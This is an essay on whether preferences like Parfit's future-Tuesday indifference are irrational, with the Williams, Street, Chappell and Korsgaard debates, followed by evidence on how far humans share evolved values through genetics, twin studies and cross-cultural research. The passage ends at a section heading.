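According to Kogelmann in the Stanford journal *The Dualist*, Williams rejects external reasons because he holds that a reason must be capable of explaining what an agent does, and that external reasons cannot do so. Nothing explains Owen's enlisting unless it motivates him. Suppose he comes to believe what his relatives tell him, and the belief moves him to enlist. For them to have been right all along, Owen would have to acquire this new motive by reasoning correctly. But correct reasoning has to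 start from a motive he already has, and by hypothesis he has none that would lead him to enlist, since otherwise the reason would have been internal.

Christine Korsgaard argued in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) that Williams's argument depends on what counts as reasoning correctly. If reflecting well would lead anyone to care about certain things, whatever they cared about before, then everyone has a reason to care about them and Williams's condition is met. Williams can rule this out only by assuming Hume's view of what reasoning can do. His argument therefore shows what follows if Hume was right, but gives someone who agrees with Parfit little reason to change their mind.

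Williams's view still leaves much room for criticism. Williams later described a man who treats his wife badly and does not care. We can call him selfish, inconsiderate or brutal, and these may all be true. We can also tell him that he has a reason to be kinder if he loves his children and his behaviour is frightening them, or if he would be ashamed to see himself as his wife sees him. But if nothing in him could ever respond to such a reason, we can't truthfully say he has one. Similarly, a critic of a stamp collector may show that the man's passion rests on a false belief, or that he would lose interest if he vividly imagined where it was leading him. If the passion survives all of this, Williams allows the critic to dislike it but not to call it an error.

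### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit designed his best-known example to pass every test of this sort. A man cares greatly about the quality of his experiences and cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, he minds what happens to him as much as anyone would. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

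He has no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a conventional division of the calendar. Someone might choose the worse of two pains as a penance, to toughen himself, or because he believed that suffering brings wisdom. This man has no such purpose, nor any other reason for his indifference.

At any one time his preferences can be consistent. On Monday we could predict them by adding up the pain he expects on every future day except Tuesdays. If the agony of the Tuesday operation measures 100 and the mild pain of the Wednesday operation measures 1, the first adds nothing to his total and the second adds 1, so he prefers the first. Preferences that follow a total like this can't be circular.

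His preferences do change over time, however. Suppose he is due to have the mild operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays a coin to exchange it for the agonising one on Tuesday. When the surgeon starts on Tuesday, he pays another coin to stop and have the mild operation on Wednesday after all. He ends up with his original operation and two fewer coins. He can avoid the loss by looking ahead and refusing Monday's exchange, as the collector with the circular preferences could avoid hers. Still, a critic might say that the problem is the change in his preferences, and that his indifference to pain on Tuesdays would be harmless if it lasted when Tuesday came.

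Parfit's own objection concerns why the man prefers the agony, not the changes. The only available explanation is that it will come on a Tuesday. Parfit says this is no reason, and that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. The man cares less about some pains because of when they occur, not because of what they are like, and the line he draws is arbitrary.

Two other characters in *Reasons and Persons* make similar distinctions. One gives full weight to what will happen to him in the next 12 months and half weight to everything afterwards. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks 11 months from now, because at half weight the three weeks count as one and a half. The other is deeply concerned about people who live within a mile of his home and cares little about anyone further away. He will give generously to flood victims nearby but nothing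 to similar victims a mile and a quarter away. Both attitudes are crude versions of common ones, since most people care more about the near future than the distant future, and more about their own community than about strangers. Parfit thought that caring gradually less about more distant pains might be defensible, but he could not see how a pain could matter half as much because it came in week 53 and not in week 52.

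Podgorski doubts one half of the complaint, because it is often perfectly reasonable to care about a pain for something other than how it feels. Nobody thinks you irrational for minding your child's pain more than a stranger's, even though being your child's is not part of how the pain feels. The complaint must therefore depend on the charge that the line is arbitrary, which Podgorski sets out as an argument: a rational person's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences; the day on which a pain falls is an arbitrary difference; the man's preferences respond to it; so he is irrational.

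"Arbitrary" here means that the difference gives no reason to prefer one thing to the other. People can rationally prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, because those who do generally like its taste more, and that is a good reason to prefer it. The man who prefers agony on Tuesday to agony on Wednesday has no such reason, because both would feel equally bad to him.

A Humean will reject the opening step. If there are no reasons to want one thing for its own sake rather than another, then every basic preference responds to a difference that provides no reason, including ordinary people's preference for mild pain over agony. Meghan Sullivan, who defends the ban on arbitrary preferences, calls it an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski thinks this is a mistake, and he seems right, because someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason doesn't have preferences that conflict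 with one another, as circular preferences do. The man's critic might reply that consistency means treating like cases alike, but the two of them disagree about whether a pain on Tuesday and a pain on Wednesday are alike in every way that matters. Broome's question about Maurice's holidays also depended on which differences matter.

A smaller difficulty is that people can rationally act on false beliefs, as when someone drinks poison that he reasonably takes for water. So perhaps a man who sincerely believed that Tuesdays mattered less would be mistaken but not irrational. That doesn't help Parfit's man, who has no such belief and just doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays.

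### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own evaluative outlook. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that philosophers judge the man too quickly because they have not imagined him in enough detail. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she distinguished two versions of him.

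In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges agony for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he regrets the arrangement and tries to escape it. It is almost as if a different person occupied his body on Tuesdays. If we are appalled, we may be reacting to what the man on Monday does to the man on Tuesday, which looks more like cruelty than an error in reasoning.

In the other version, the man is as indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday as he was beforehand, and he has no regrets afterwards. Street called this character Indy and imagined that a bizarre course of evolution had given his kind a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays a calm comes over him. He feels the surgeon's knife but is detached from the pain, as a Buddhist monk might be while walking over hot coals. Street argued that once we see Indy clearly, we no longer want to say he has made a mistake. A fully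 coherent person who was indifferent to Tuesdays would be a strange creature with values unlike ours, but would not be irrational.

Richard Chappell replied that Indy is not an example of someone who cares less about pain because it falls on a Tuesday. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he might notice one morning that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. His detachment therefore doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. He prefers to have his operations on days when they won't make him suffer, as anybody would.

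To get the case that Parfit intended, Chappell says, we must hold the experience constant. The man's psychology should be the same every day, and his indifference should attach to Tuesday as such. He is then offered a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences:

- On Tuesday the machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, and will make him believe that it is Wednesday if that is needed to stop him from detaching himself.
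- On Wednesday the machine will give him moderate suffering.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the Tuesday session. Chappell thinks this makes Indy a problem for Street. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all and had only been lucky enough not to have any. If he chooses Tuesday, he is truly indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable.

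The reply shows that Indy is a poor model for the original case. It may not show that the man who chooses Tuesday is irrational, because he could be entirely coherent. While the machine is running, he believes it is Wednesday and is desperate for it to stop. When he comes out and learns that it was Tuesday, he is relieved, because by his standards the suffering did not count. Street could say that he is simply a stranger creature than Indy.

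Chappell acknowledges that his verdict rests on intuition, and the intuition is strong. A Humean might explain it away by saying that anyone we have ever met who asked for agony on Tuesday would have been confused or would have regretted it, so we find it hard to imagine someone who is clear-headed and would have no regrets. That explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally well if the intuition were correct. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most arguments for and against caring about when things happen, and suggests that direct intuitions about cases may be the best evidence we have.

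Podgorski also offers a simpler example. Parfit's man with the Tuesdays treats some weekdays differently from others and the future differently from the present, and either habit might be what bothers us. Podgorski's Garfield has only the first habit. He hates the idea of having pain on a Monday, whether past, present or future, though it feels no different then. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. Suppose he has forgotten a painful accident from his childhood and assumes it took place on a Monday. He is relieved to find out that it was a Tuesday. Garfield never regrets anything or works against his earlier plans. He still seems defective to most people, which suggests that the changes of mind were not the whole problem with Parfit's man.

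### Preferring pain to be in the past

Most people have a preference about pain that depends on when it occurs. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, quotes Parfit's example. You wake up in hospital with no memory of going to sleep. You are there for a safe but extremely painful operation, and you can't have an anaesthetic because you have to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards the staff give each patient a drug that makes him forget the last few hours. The nurse knows that you are one of two patients, but can't remember which. Either you had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or you will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check, which do you hope is true?

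Nearly everyone hopes that they had the ten hours of agony yesterday. They prefer a life with nine more hours of agony because that agony is over. Philosophers call this preference future bias. According to *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias*, experiments have recently confirmed that people have this bias.

The preference resembles indifference to Tuesdays in the respects that Parfit criticised. The pain would feel the same on either day, and someone who gives full weight to today's pain but none to yesterday's draws a sharp line between past and future rather than discounting gradually. Yet Phillips lists Arthur Prior, Caspar Hare, Chris Heathwood and several other philosophers who regard future bias as rationally permissible or even required. David Brink, Tom Dougherty and a few others have raised difficulties for that view.

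The usual defence is that nobody can change the past, so there is no point in caring about it. Phillips answers that if you were certain to be tortured this afternoon, you would mind it much more than if it had happened this morning, even though you couldn't change it in either case. She also cites experiments by Latham and colleagues (2021), in which the belief that the past has no practical relevance played a part in people's preferences, but people still wanted their pain to be in the past when they imagined that they could affect the past.

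Parfit used the comparison to challenge people who condemn bias towards the near future. The natural objection to that bias is that a mere difference in when something happens can't affect how much it matters. But if so, it can't matter whether an operation was yesterday or is today, and you should hope for the short one. Anyone who finds the preference for past pain obviously sensible therefore needs a different objection to impatience, and to the man with the Tuesdays. They may well find an objection to him, since they could say that it matters whether a pain is still to come, but not which day of the week it falls on. That is a judgement about what is worth caring about, though, and it doesn't follow from the requirement of consistency.

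Parfit thought that people would be better off without the bias towards the future. This is an objection to the bias's effects, so it does not show that the bias has what Hubin calls noninstrumental irrationality.

Phillips tries to dissolve the puzzle by arguing that a preference can be rational or irrational only if the person could in principle imagine both alternatives and judge between them on that basis. For pains and pleasures, this means imagining them from the inside, with every feature that bears on the choice. She argues that future-biased preferences never meet this condition, so they are neither rational nor irrational. Her view is understandable, because imagining ten hours of surgery from the inside means imagining it going on, and nothing in the experience marks it as over.

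Almost everyone who considers the hospital case feels sure that the preference makes sense, which counts against her proposal, and she admits that her conclusion is counterintuitive. But if she is right, philosophers can condemn impatience without having to explain why they approve of relief.

### Agony still to come

Parfit later used the same idea to argue against all desire-based views. Suppose you know you will be in agony next year unless you act now, and you don't care. He thought it obvious that you have a reason to act. A view like Williams's seems to imply that you have none, unless sound deliberation would make you care.

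Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a disagreement over this among defenders of desire-based views. His example is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff edge without a rope. A friend warns him that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, and he replies that he couldn't care less. Street and others hold that only present desires give people reasons. On their view, if the mountaineer means what he says, he has no reason now to be careful, though he will have every reason to regret his carelessness later.

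David Sobel disagrees. In his view, agony by definition involves wanting it to stop, so the mountaineer will have a desire, and therefore a reason, once he is in agony. Sobel adds a principle of rationality that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. By this principle, the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays would be irrational, because he will certainly want the agony to stop once it has begun. This argument doesn't appeal to what is worth caring about.

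Shemmer objects that Sobel's principle has implausible implications. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and devote yourself to getting rich, a life that doesn't appeal to you now. The principle implies that you should start working towards that fortune today. Sobel also argues that your future self is you, so its concerns are yours. Shemmer replies that your birthday ten years from now is also yours, but you don't need to celebrate it now.

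His own solution is that people often misjudge what they care about, and so have good reason to adopt stable policies of looking after their future interests, whatever they feel at the moment. The mountaineer who says he couldn't care less is quite likely wrong about himself, as most reckless people seem to be. But this solution gives no argument against someone who really does not care, which is how Parfit described the man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays.

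One complaint about Sobel's principle is that it applies to people whether or not they want to follow it. Sobel replies that the same is true of the requirement to take the means to one's ends, which defenders of desire-based views have always accepted.

### Korsgaard's argument about means

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argued that the requirement to take the means to an end has no authority unless the end itself has some. On her view, people who deny that ends can have such authority are not entitled to accept the requirement.

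Suppose a man says he intends to learn to swim. He knows he has to get into the water, but whenever he reaches the edge of the pool he goes home. To say he is violating a requirement to pursue his ends, we need to identify an end he is failing to serve. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, then at the pool his end is to stay dry, and going home achieves it. On this view nobody could ever fail to pursue his ends, because whatever he does shows what they are, and a requirement that nobody could violate would not guide anyone.

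So his end must be able to persist while he is acting against it. A strong wish to swim earlier in the week does not explain why he ought to get into the water now, when he would much rather not. Korsgaard concluded that learning to swim must have some claim on him that does not vary with his wishes, for instance because he has committed himself to it and regards the commitment as a reason. A theory that contains only the instrumental requirement is therefore unstable, because anyone who accepts that people ought to take the means to their ends must also accept that something makes at least some ends worth pursuing.

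The Humean answer relies on the wide-scope reading, which forbids only a combination of attitudes. The man could comply by giving up swimming, so the requirement doesn't imply that he has any reason to swim. His end can persist while he acts against it because having an end involves being generally disposed to take the means to it, and a general disposition can fail on a particular occasion. Similarly, a competent accountant who makes a mistake in adding up a column still knows how to add. The man can therefore fail to serve an end he has, whether or not the end is worth anything.

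This answer spares the Humean from saying that ends have authority, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care about avoiding the forbidden combination. The Humean can't explain this by saying that people want to be coherent. A man who lacks the habit of taking the means to his ends can't acquire it from another desire, because he would need the habit to act on that desire too. At least one requirement of rationality therefore seems to have a force that doesn't come from people's desires.

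Once the Humean accepts one such requirement, he needs a reason to reject a second that forbids arbitrary preferences. His best reason is probably Sobel's observation that the instrumental requirement creates no new concerns. It requires a person only to act in ways that serve what he already cares about, whereas a ban on ignoring Tuesdays would require him to care about something he doesn't. This difference is real, and it explains why a Humean finds the first requirement more congenial. But a critic who thinks there are reasons to care about things will not see why rationality should be restricted to requirements of that kind.

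Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would not show that the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays has an irrational end. It implies that his ends need some authority, but if committing himself to an end is enough to provide it, he can commit himself to avoiding pain on Wednesdays but not on Tuesdays as firmly as anyone else commits to learning to swim.

### The premises at stake

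Anyone who says it is irrational not to care about one's own pain on future Tuesdays must reject one of Hume's two premises. Parfit rejects the premise that reason judges only truth and falsehood, and says that it also judges what is worth wanting. Someone persuaded by Anscombe and Quinn might instead reject the premise that a desire doesn't present anything as true, and say that it presents its object as good. They must also say that there are facts about what is good, because otherwise no desire could be mistaken about it.

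A Humean who keeps both premises as Hume wrote them can't call the man who won't get into the pool irrational, since nothing he thinks is false. Most Humeans would rather change the premise about truth and falsehood, so that reason also judges whether a person's attitudes fit together. They can then criticise both that man and the collector with the circular preferences. But they must give up the premise that a rational person's preferences never respond to arbitrary differences, and with it the belief that someone who coherently chooses agony on a Tuesday has made a mistake.

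## How far humans share one evolved value system

A man who coherently chooses agony on a Tuesday is hard to believe in, partly because nobody has met one. People mostly want food, company, respect and an end to pain, and Robert Miles relied on that similarity when he explained why speakers rarely say which goal they have in mind. Some evolutionary psychologists explain the similarity by the psychological unity of humankind, the claim that all humans share the same complex mental adaptations. A complex adaptation is an evolved trait that needs many genes working together, such as the eye. The machinery behind fear or sexual jealousy might be a mental example.

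### Why sex makes complex adaptations nearly universal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that the claim is compatible with genetics, even though everyone except an identical twin has a unique set of genes. They compared a body to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose can vary without affecting anything, and a part can be slightly better or worse than usual. But if a mechanic fits a part of a radically different design, the engine stops unless he also changes the parts around it.

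An organ depends on hundreds or thousands of genes whose effects have to fit together. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, so it would soon break up any large set of genes that work together if only some people had it. A child reliably inherits the whole set only if nearly everyone carries it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gives an example with numbers. An adaptation needs six genes, and 10 per cent of the population carries each one, independently of the others. The proportion of people who have all six is:

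0.1⁶ = 0.000001

That is one person in a million, and she would probably not pass the adaptation on. Suppose she has one copy of each gene and has a child with someone from the same population, where carriers also have one copy. The child has a 0.5 chance of getting any given gene from her and a 0.05 chance of getting it from the father, so the chance of getting it from at least one of them is 0.525. The chance of getting all six is 0.525⁶, or about one in 48. The working combination is too rare and too short-lived for selection to favour it.

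The proportion of people with the whole adaptation becomes large only when each gene is already very common:

| People carrying each gene | People carrying all six |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time. Suppose gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, and gene B helps only in a body that also has A. If B raises the number of offspring by 5 per cent in those bodies, its average advantage is 0.5 per cent while a tenth of the population has A, and almost 5 per cent once nearly everyone does. Yudkowsky concludes that A must become nearly universal before there is much selection for B. One reader replied under the essay that B could still spread while only 20 per cent of people had A, provided it did no harm to the rest. The reader is right, but this wouldn't produce lasting differences in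 design, because A and B would both keep spreading until nearly everybody had them, unless something kept one of them rare.

Tooby and Cosmides argue that men and women share a genetic design despite having different organs, since men also carry almost all the genes for building a uterus. Everyone has the genes for both male and female development, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between them. Similarly, diet determines whether a female becomes a worker or a queen in some ants.

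Tooby and Cosmides think that much of the genetic variety among people is a defence against disease. Parasites breed so fast that they can adapt to one person's proteins within her lifetime, which makes a child with different proteins harder to infect. They compare people to three houses built to the same floor plan from wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two, but the families in all three live in identical rooms. They also cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation is found among members of the same group, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same race, and 7 per cent between races.

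The argument about recombination is strong, but it applies to values only if values depend on complex adaptations. Tooby and Cosmides supported that premise partly with evidence from artificial intelligence, where programmers had found that even moving a few blocks around required elaborate built-in procedures. That evidence is weaker now because machines can learn many such tasks from examples with little built-in knowledge, though they usually need far more examples than a child gets. If people learn some of their values in a similar way, how widely those values are shared might depend on how similar people's childhoods are.

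### Many motives instead of one aim

Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of a gene, but Yudkowsky explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why reproduction isn't the value that all humans share. Selection increases what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an individual's genes that survive through her relatives as well as through her own children. Nobody had that concept before the twentieth century, and no animal could have planned its life around it.

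Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that enjoys the taste of fat can learn which prey is fattiest, even though it can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. Brains therefore evolved to reward many things that had usually led to offspring, including food, sex, helping siblings, making allies and finding things out. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these things. Replacing these rewards with a single wish to reproduce would have required many changes at once, which selection cannot make.

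People still want what once helped their ancestors have children, whether or not it does now, so they use contraception without feeling they have missed the point of sex, and they eat sweets that are bad for them.

If humans have inherited a common set of values, it is a collection of wants that often conflict, unlike the stamp collector's single goal. Sharing these wants doesn't settle how anyone should trade one against another. The father in the earlier example values an evening with his daughter at 5 and a stamp auction at 3. A second father with the same two motives might value them at 3 and 5. The two men would make opposite choices every week despite having the same kinds of desire.

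### Genetic differences that survive

Selection usually uses up variation, because the better variant replaces the others. The exception is a variant that does better the rarer it is. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and John Maynard Smith's model of hawks and doves shows how it works. Two animals compete for a prize worth 20 units of fitness. Two hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs 100. A dove gives way to a hawk, and two doves share the prize. If p is the proportion of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

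Hawk: p × (20 − 100)/2 + (1 − p) × 20 = 20 − 60p

Dove: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 10p

Hawks and doves do equally well when p, the fraction of hawks, is 0.2. Hawks do better than doves and increase when they are rarer than that, and do worse when they are more common. Selection therefore keeps both strategies in the population indefinitely, and human populations might contain a stable minority of ruthless people for the same reason.

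But the model doesn't require two kinds of animal, because the result is the same if every animal plays hawk one time in five. Tooby and Cosmides add that a complicated strategy can't depend on a large set of genes that some people have and others lack, since recombination would break up the set. A single gene could switch between strategies, as in sex determination. But they expect evolution to have favoured letting the environment set the strategy in most cases, because a person who can become aggressive where others exploit the meek, and peaceful where others punish aggression, will do better than someone whose genes fixed his strategy at conception. They think genetic personality types are possible but probably rare.

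Small genetic differences pose a more serious difficulty for the idea of shared values, as Tooby and Cosmides accept, because they can change the strength of a motive without altering its design. Everyone may have the same machinery for anger, while some people anger more easily. Tooby and Cosmides ask us to imagine identical people who each receive 10,000 microscopic brain lesions in random places. Every brain would keep its general plan, but tastes, talents and thresholds would vary from person to person.

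In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) gave each participant a score that combined many genetic variants associated with neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood. The score was related to people's priorities across the whole range of values measured, in opposite directions for values that tend to conflict. Perhaps anxious people care more about safety and less about adventure. The study doesn't show how the genes have their effect, but it fits the idea that many genetic variants with small effects adjust the weights of motives that everyone has.

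### What twin studies say about values

Twin studies try to measure how much such variants matter. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. Suppose that scores for some value correlate at 0.40 between identical twins and at 0.25 between fraternal twins. The simplest method doubles the difference:

heritability = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30

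It assigns another 0.10 to the environment the twins share, such as their home, and the remaining 0.60 to whatever makes even identical twins differ. The 0.60 includes measurement error.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of values, reports heritability estimates between 24.5 and 85.7 per cent. That range is too wide for any single figure to be informative, and it leaves out estimates that were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The environment that family members share generally had weaker effects, and environments they don't share accounted for some of the variation in every value.

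*Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Each participant read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to take risks, and rated how similar they were to each one. Parents and children resembled one another mainly because of shared genes, and the researchers found no evidence that parents influenced their children's priorities in any other way. But the largest source of differences was the environment that relatives don't share. Some of this estimated effect must be measurement error, since the scales had a reliability of only about 0.7.

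Studies of moral attitudes have produced less consistent results. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports that Timothy Bates examined answers from 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. He estimated heritability at 58 per cent for wanting to help everyone impartially and 42 per cent for being willing to harm some people for a greater good.

Other researchers have tested Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgement to several innate concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. The political scientist Kevin Smith expected these concerns to be heritable and stable, but he and his colleagues found little evidence of either, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*. Zakharin and Bates (2022) then found significant heritability in two studies with a total of 2,020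 participants, though for two broad groups of concerns.

Heritability is the share of the variation among people in one population that is associated with their genetic differences. It describes differences between people, so a heritability of 50 per cent for kindness doesn't mean that half of a person's kindness comes from her genes. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the number of legs has a heritability of zero, because almost everyone is born with two, although genes plainly specify it. If all parents loved their children equally, parental love would also have zero heritability, even if it were entirely innate. The heritability of a value therefore doesn't show whether it is innate or learned.

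Heritability also doesn't show whether values can change. A war might make everyone in a country care more about security without changing the differences among them, so heritability would stay the same. The estimates depend on the model too. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that when parents pass on their culture, this can produce the same pattern of family resemblance as passing on their genes, and that researchers may need data on adopted children to tell the two apart.

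Even with these doubts, the twin studies are evidence against the version of psychological unity in which all humans inherit the same priorities. If the studies are roughly right, people's priorities differ partly because their genes do. This doesn't count against a shared list of motives, because twin studies measure only how people differ.

### Evidence from many cultures

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed features that ethnographers had reported in every culture. The list has several hundred entries, including jokes, promises, gossip, sexual jealousy, a concept of fairness, a preference for sweet things and rules against murder. Yudkowsky says that anthropologists hardly bother to report such features. They may write down a newly discovered tribe's stories, for example, without noting that the tribe tells stories.

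Brown's list describes societies, however, and a society can forbid murder even though some of its members enjoy killing. The list also includes favouring one's own group, so it doesn't show which values people would defend. Some universals may have spread by contact or arisen because people everywhere face the same problems. For example, people can discover that cooked food is easier to chew without having a gene for cooking.

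Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence is facial expressions. He says that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same expressions. The classic support is a 1971 study by Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen of the Fore people of New Guinea, most of whom had seen few outsiders. Participants heard a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and picked the photograph of a face that matched it. They mostly chose the same faces as Americans would, but did not distinguish fear from surprise.

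Later work suggests the claim is too simple. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) showed photographs of faces to adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, also in Papua New Guinea. The wide-eyed, gasping face that Spanish participants took for fear looked angry or threatening to the islanders. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed a large body of research and concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they frequently don't, and that they also scowl for other reasons.

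On the other side, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and that about 70 per cent of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. But people who upload videos have often watched films from one another's countries, which the Fore had not. The safest conclusion is that expressions are partly shared and vary more than Yudkowsky said. Even if expressions varied completely, people could have the same fears and show them differently, so this dispute removes one piece of evidence for shared emotions but doesn't disprove them.

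The evidence on morality is more direct. Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Modular morals*, Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues list its seven domains as family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property rights. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory on ethnographic records from 60 societies, chosen to represent different parts of the world. Coders looked for passages in which people judged these seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people considered the behaviour good. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that a man was not afraid of others. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later used a computer to search records from another 196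 societies and reached a similar result.

This agreement is impressive, but it concerns rather general matters. The coders looked for seven values chosen in advance, in accounts by ethnographers who had their own ideas of what counts as morality. Two societies can both praise loyalty and fairness and still disagree about whether a judge should help his brother. The study did not examine how people resolve such conflicts.

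The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz measured priorities by asking people what mattered to them. His questionnaires cover ten basic values, including benevolence, security, power, pleasure and self-direction. He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* reports that researchers have validated the theory in more than 80 countries.

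Schwartz and Anat Bardi (2001) compared average rankings of values from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, teachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature, ranked highest almost everywhere. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.8 or higher with the average ranking across all samples.

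Children rank values in much the same way. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* followed pupils in their early school years and found that they ranked concern for others as the most important group of values and power and achievement as the least important. In a study of twins by Kandler and colleagues, one half of the sample rated benevolence at 4.75 on average and power at 2.38 on a six-point scale.

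The rankings come from self-reports. Few people like to admit that they want to dominate others, and every society praises generosity, which may partly explain why power ranks last. Averages also hide how much individuals differ. In the same group of German twins, ratings of power had a standard deviation of 1.18, which is large on a scale from 1 to 6. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found that for most values, people differed more within countries than between them.

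### People who lack concern for others

Psychopaths are probably the best-known exception to shared human values. Psychologists use the term for people who show little empathy or remorse, manipulate others, and tend to be impulsive and antisocial. The standard measure is Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist. A trained assessor interviews the person, consults records and scores each of 20 features from 0 to 2. In North America, the usual threshold for psychopathy is a total of 30.

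Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies with 11,497 adults from the general population. The overall prevalence of psychopathy was 4.5 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent in studies that used Hare's checklist. The higher figure relies heavily on self-report questionnaires, which measure something broader. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) found a prevalence of 0.6 per cent in a survey of British households, using a short version of the checklist. Around 1 per cent is probably the best estimate for psychopathy in the strict sense. Studies looking for a natural boundary between psychopaths and everyone else have mostly found a continuum, so the figure depends partly on where researchers set the threshold.

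Linda Mealey (1995) proposed that frequency-dependent selection maintains psychopathy, because cheats do well as long as they are rare enough for other people to remain trusting. If she is right, Tooby and Cosmides's argument implies that a genetic switch or an environmental cue turns the strategy on. If psychopathy is instead the far end of a continuum that many small genetic differences help to produce, it looks more like a very weak form of a motive that is stronger in other people. No natural boundary separates psychopaths from everyone else, which slightly favours the second account.

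Psychopaths are much less alien than the stamp collector. They want money, sex, status and freedom from pain, and they get angry when someone cheats them. But they feel little or no concern for other people, which is the motive people usually appeal to when they criticize someone morally. This doesn't settle whether psychopaths would accept a pill that gave them that concern.

### Kinds of motive, their weights and people's conclusions

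The evidence that humans share the same kinds of motive is fairly strong. The genetic argument gives a reason to expect it, and researchers using different methods keep finding the same broad concerns in every region. But they describe these concerns in very general terms, and a motive that nearly every society recognises may still be weak or absent in one person in a hundred.

There is much less evidence that people weigh those motives the same way. National averages are surprisingly similar, at least in self-reports, but individuals differ a great deal, and the twin studies suggest that genes contribute to the differences. An appeal to what humans care about will therefore often name something the other person wants without showing that he should want it more than something else.

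The evidence suggests that people reach different moral conclusions. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 40 countries in 2013, 98 per cent of people in Ghana called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 6 per cent in Spain. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) gave people in ten societies stories about someone who had caused harm, for example by taking another person's bag. Whether he had done so on purpose mattered greatly to people in Los Angeles but made little difference to people on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Political opinions also change with people's surroundings. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), a twin study, found that only the environment twins share explained how their views on social issues changed over time.

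People who reach different moral conclusions may still share terminal values, because they may start from different beliefs. A Ghanaian who condemns homosexuality because he thinks God forbids it disagrees with an atheist in Madrid about a matter of fact, and each might change his mind about homosexuality if his belief about God changed. Philosophers use the term "idealised values" for what a person would value after learning the relevant facts and reflecting well. Nobody has measured these values. Researchers can survey what people care about now, but they can't give a villager on Yasawa and a lawyer in Los Angeles the same information and enough time to think, so they don't know how much of the disagreement would remain.

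## Criticising another person's terminal values from shared ground

People argue about what is worth wanting without knowing how far they would agree if they had all the facts and thought well. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such arguments can be sensible, because two people with similar values may each be wrong about what those values imply. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) answers an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell, who also criticised Street's defence of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

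### Bob, Sally and the possibility of error

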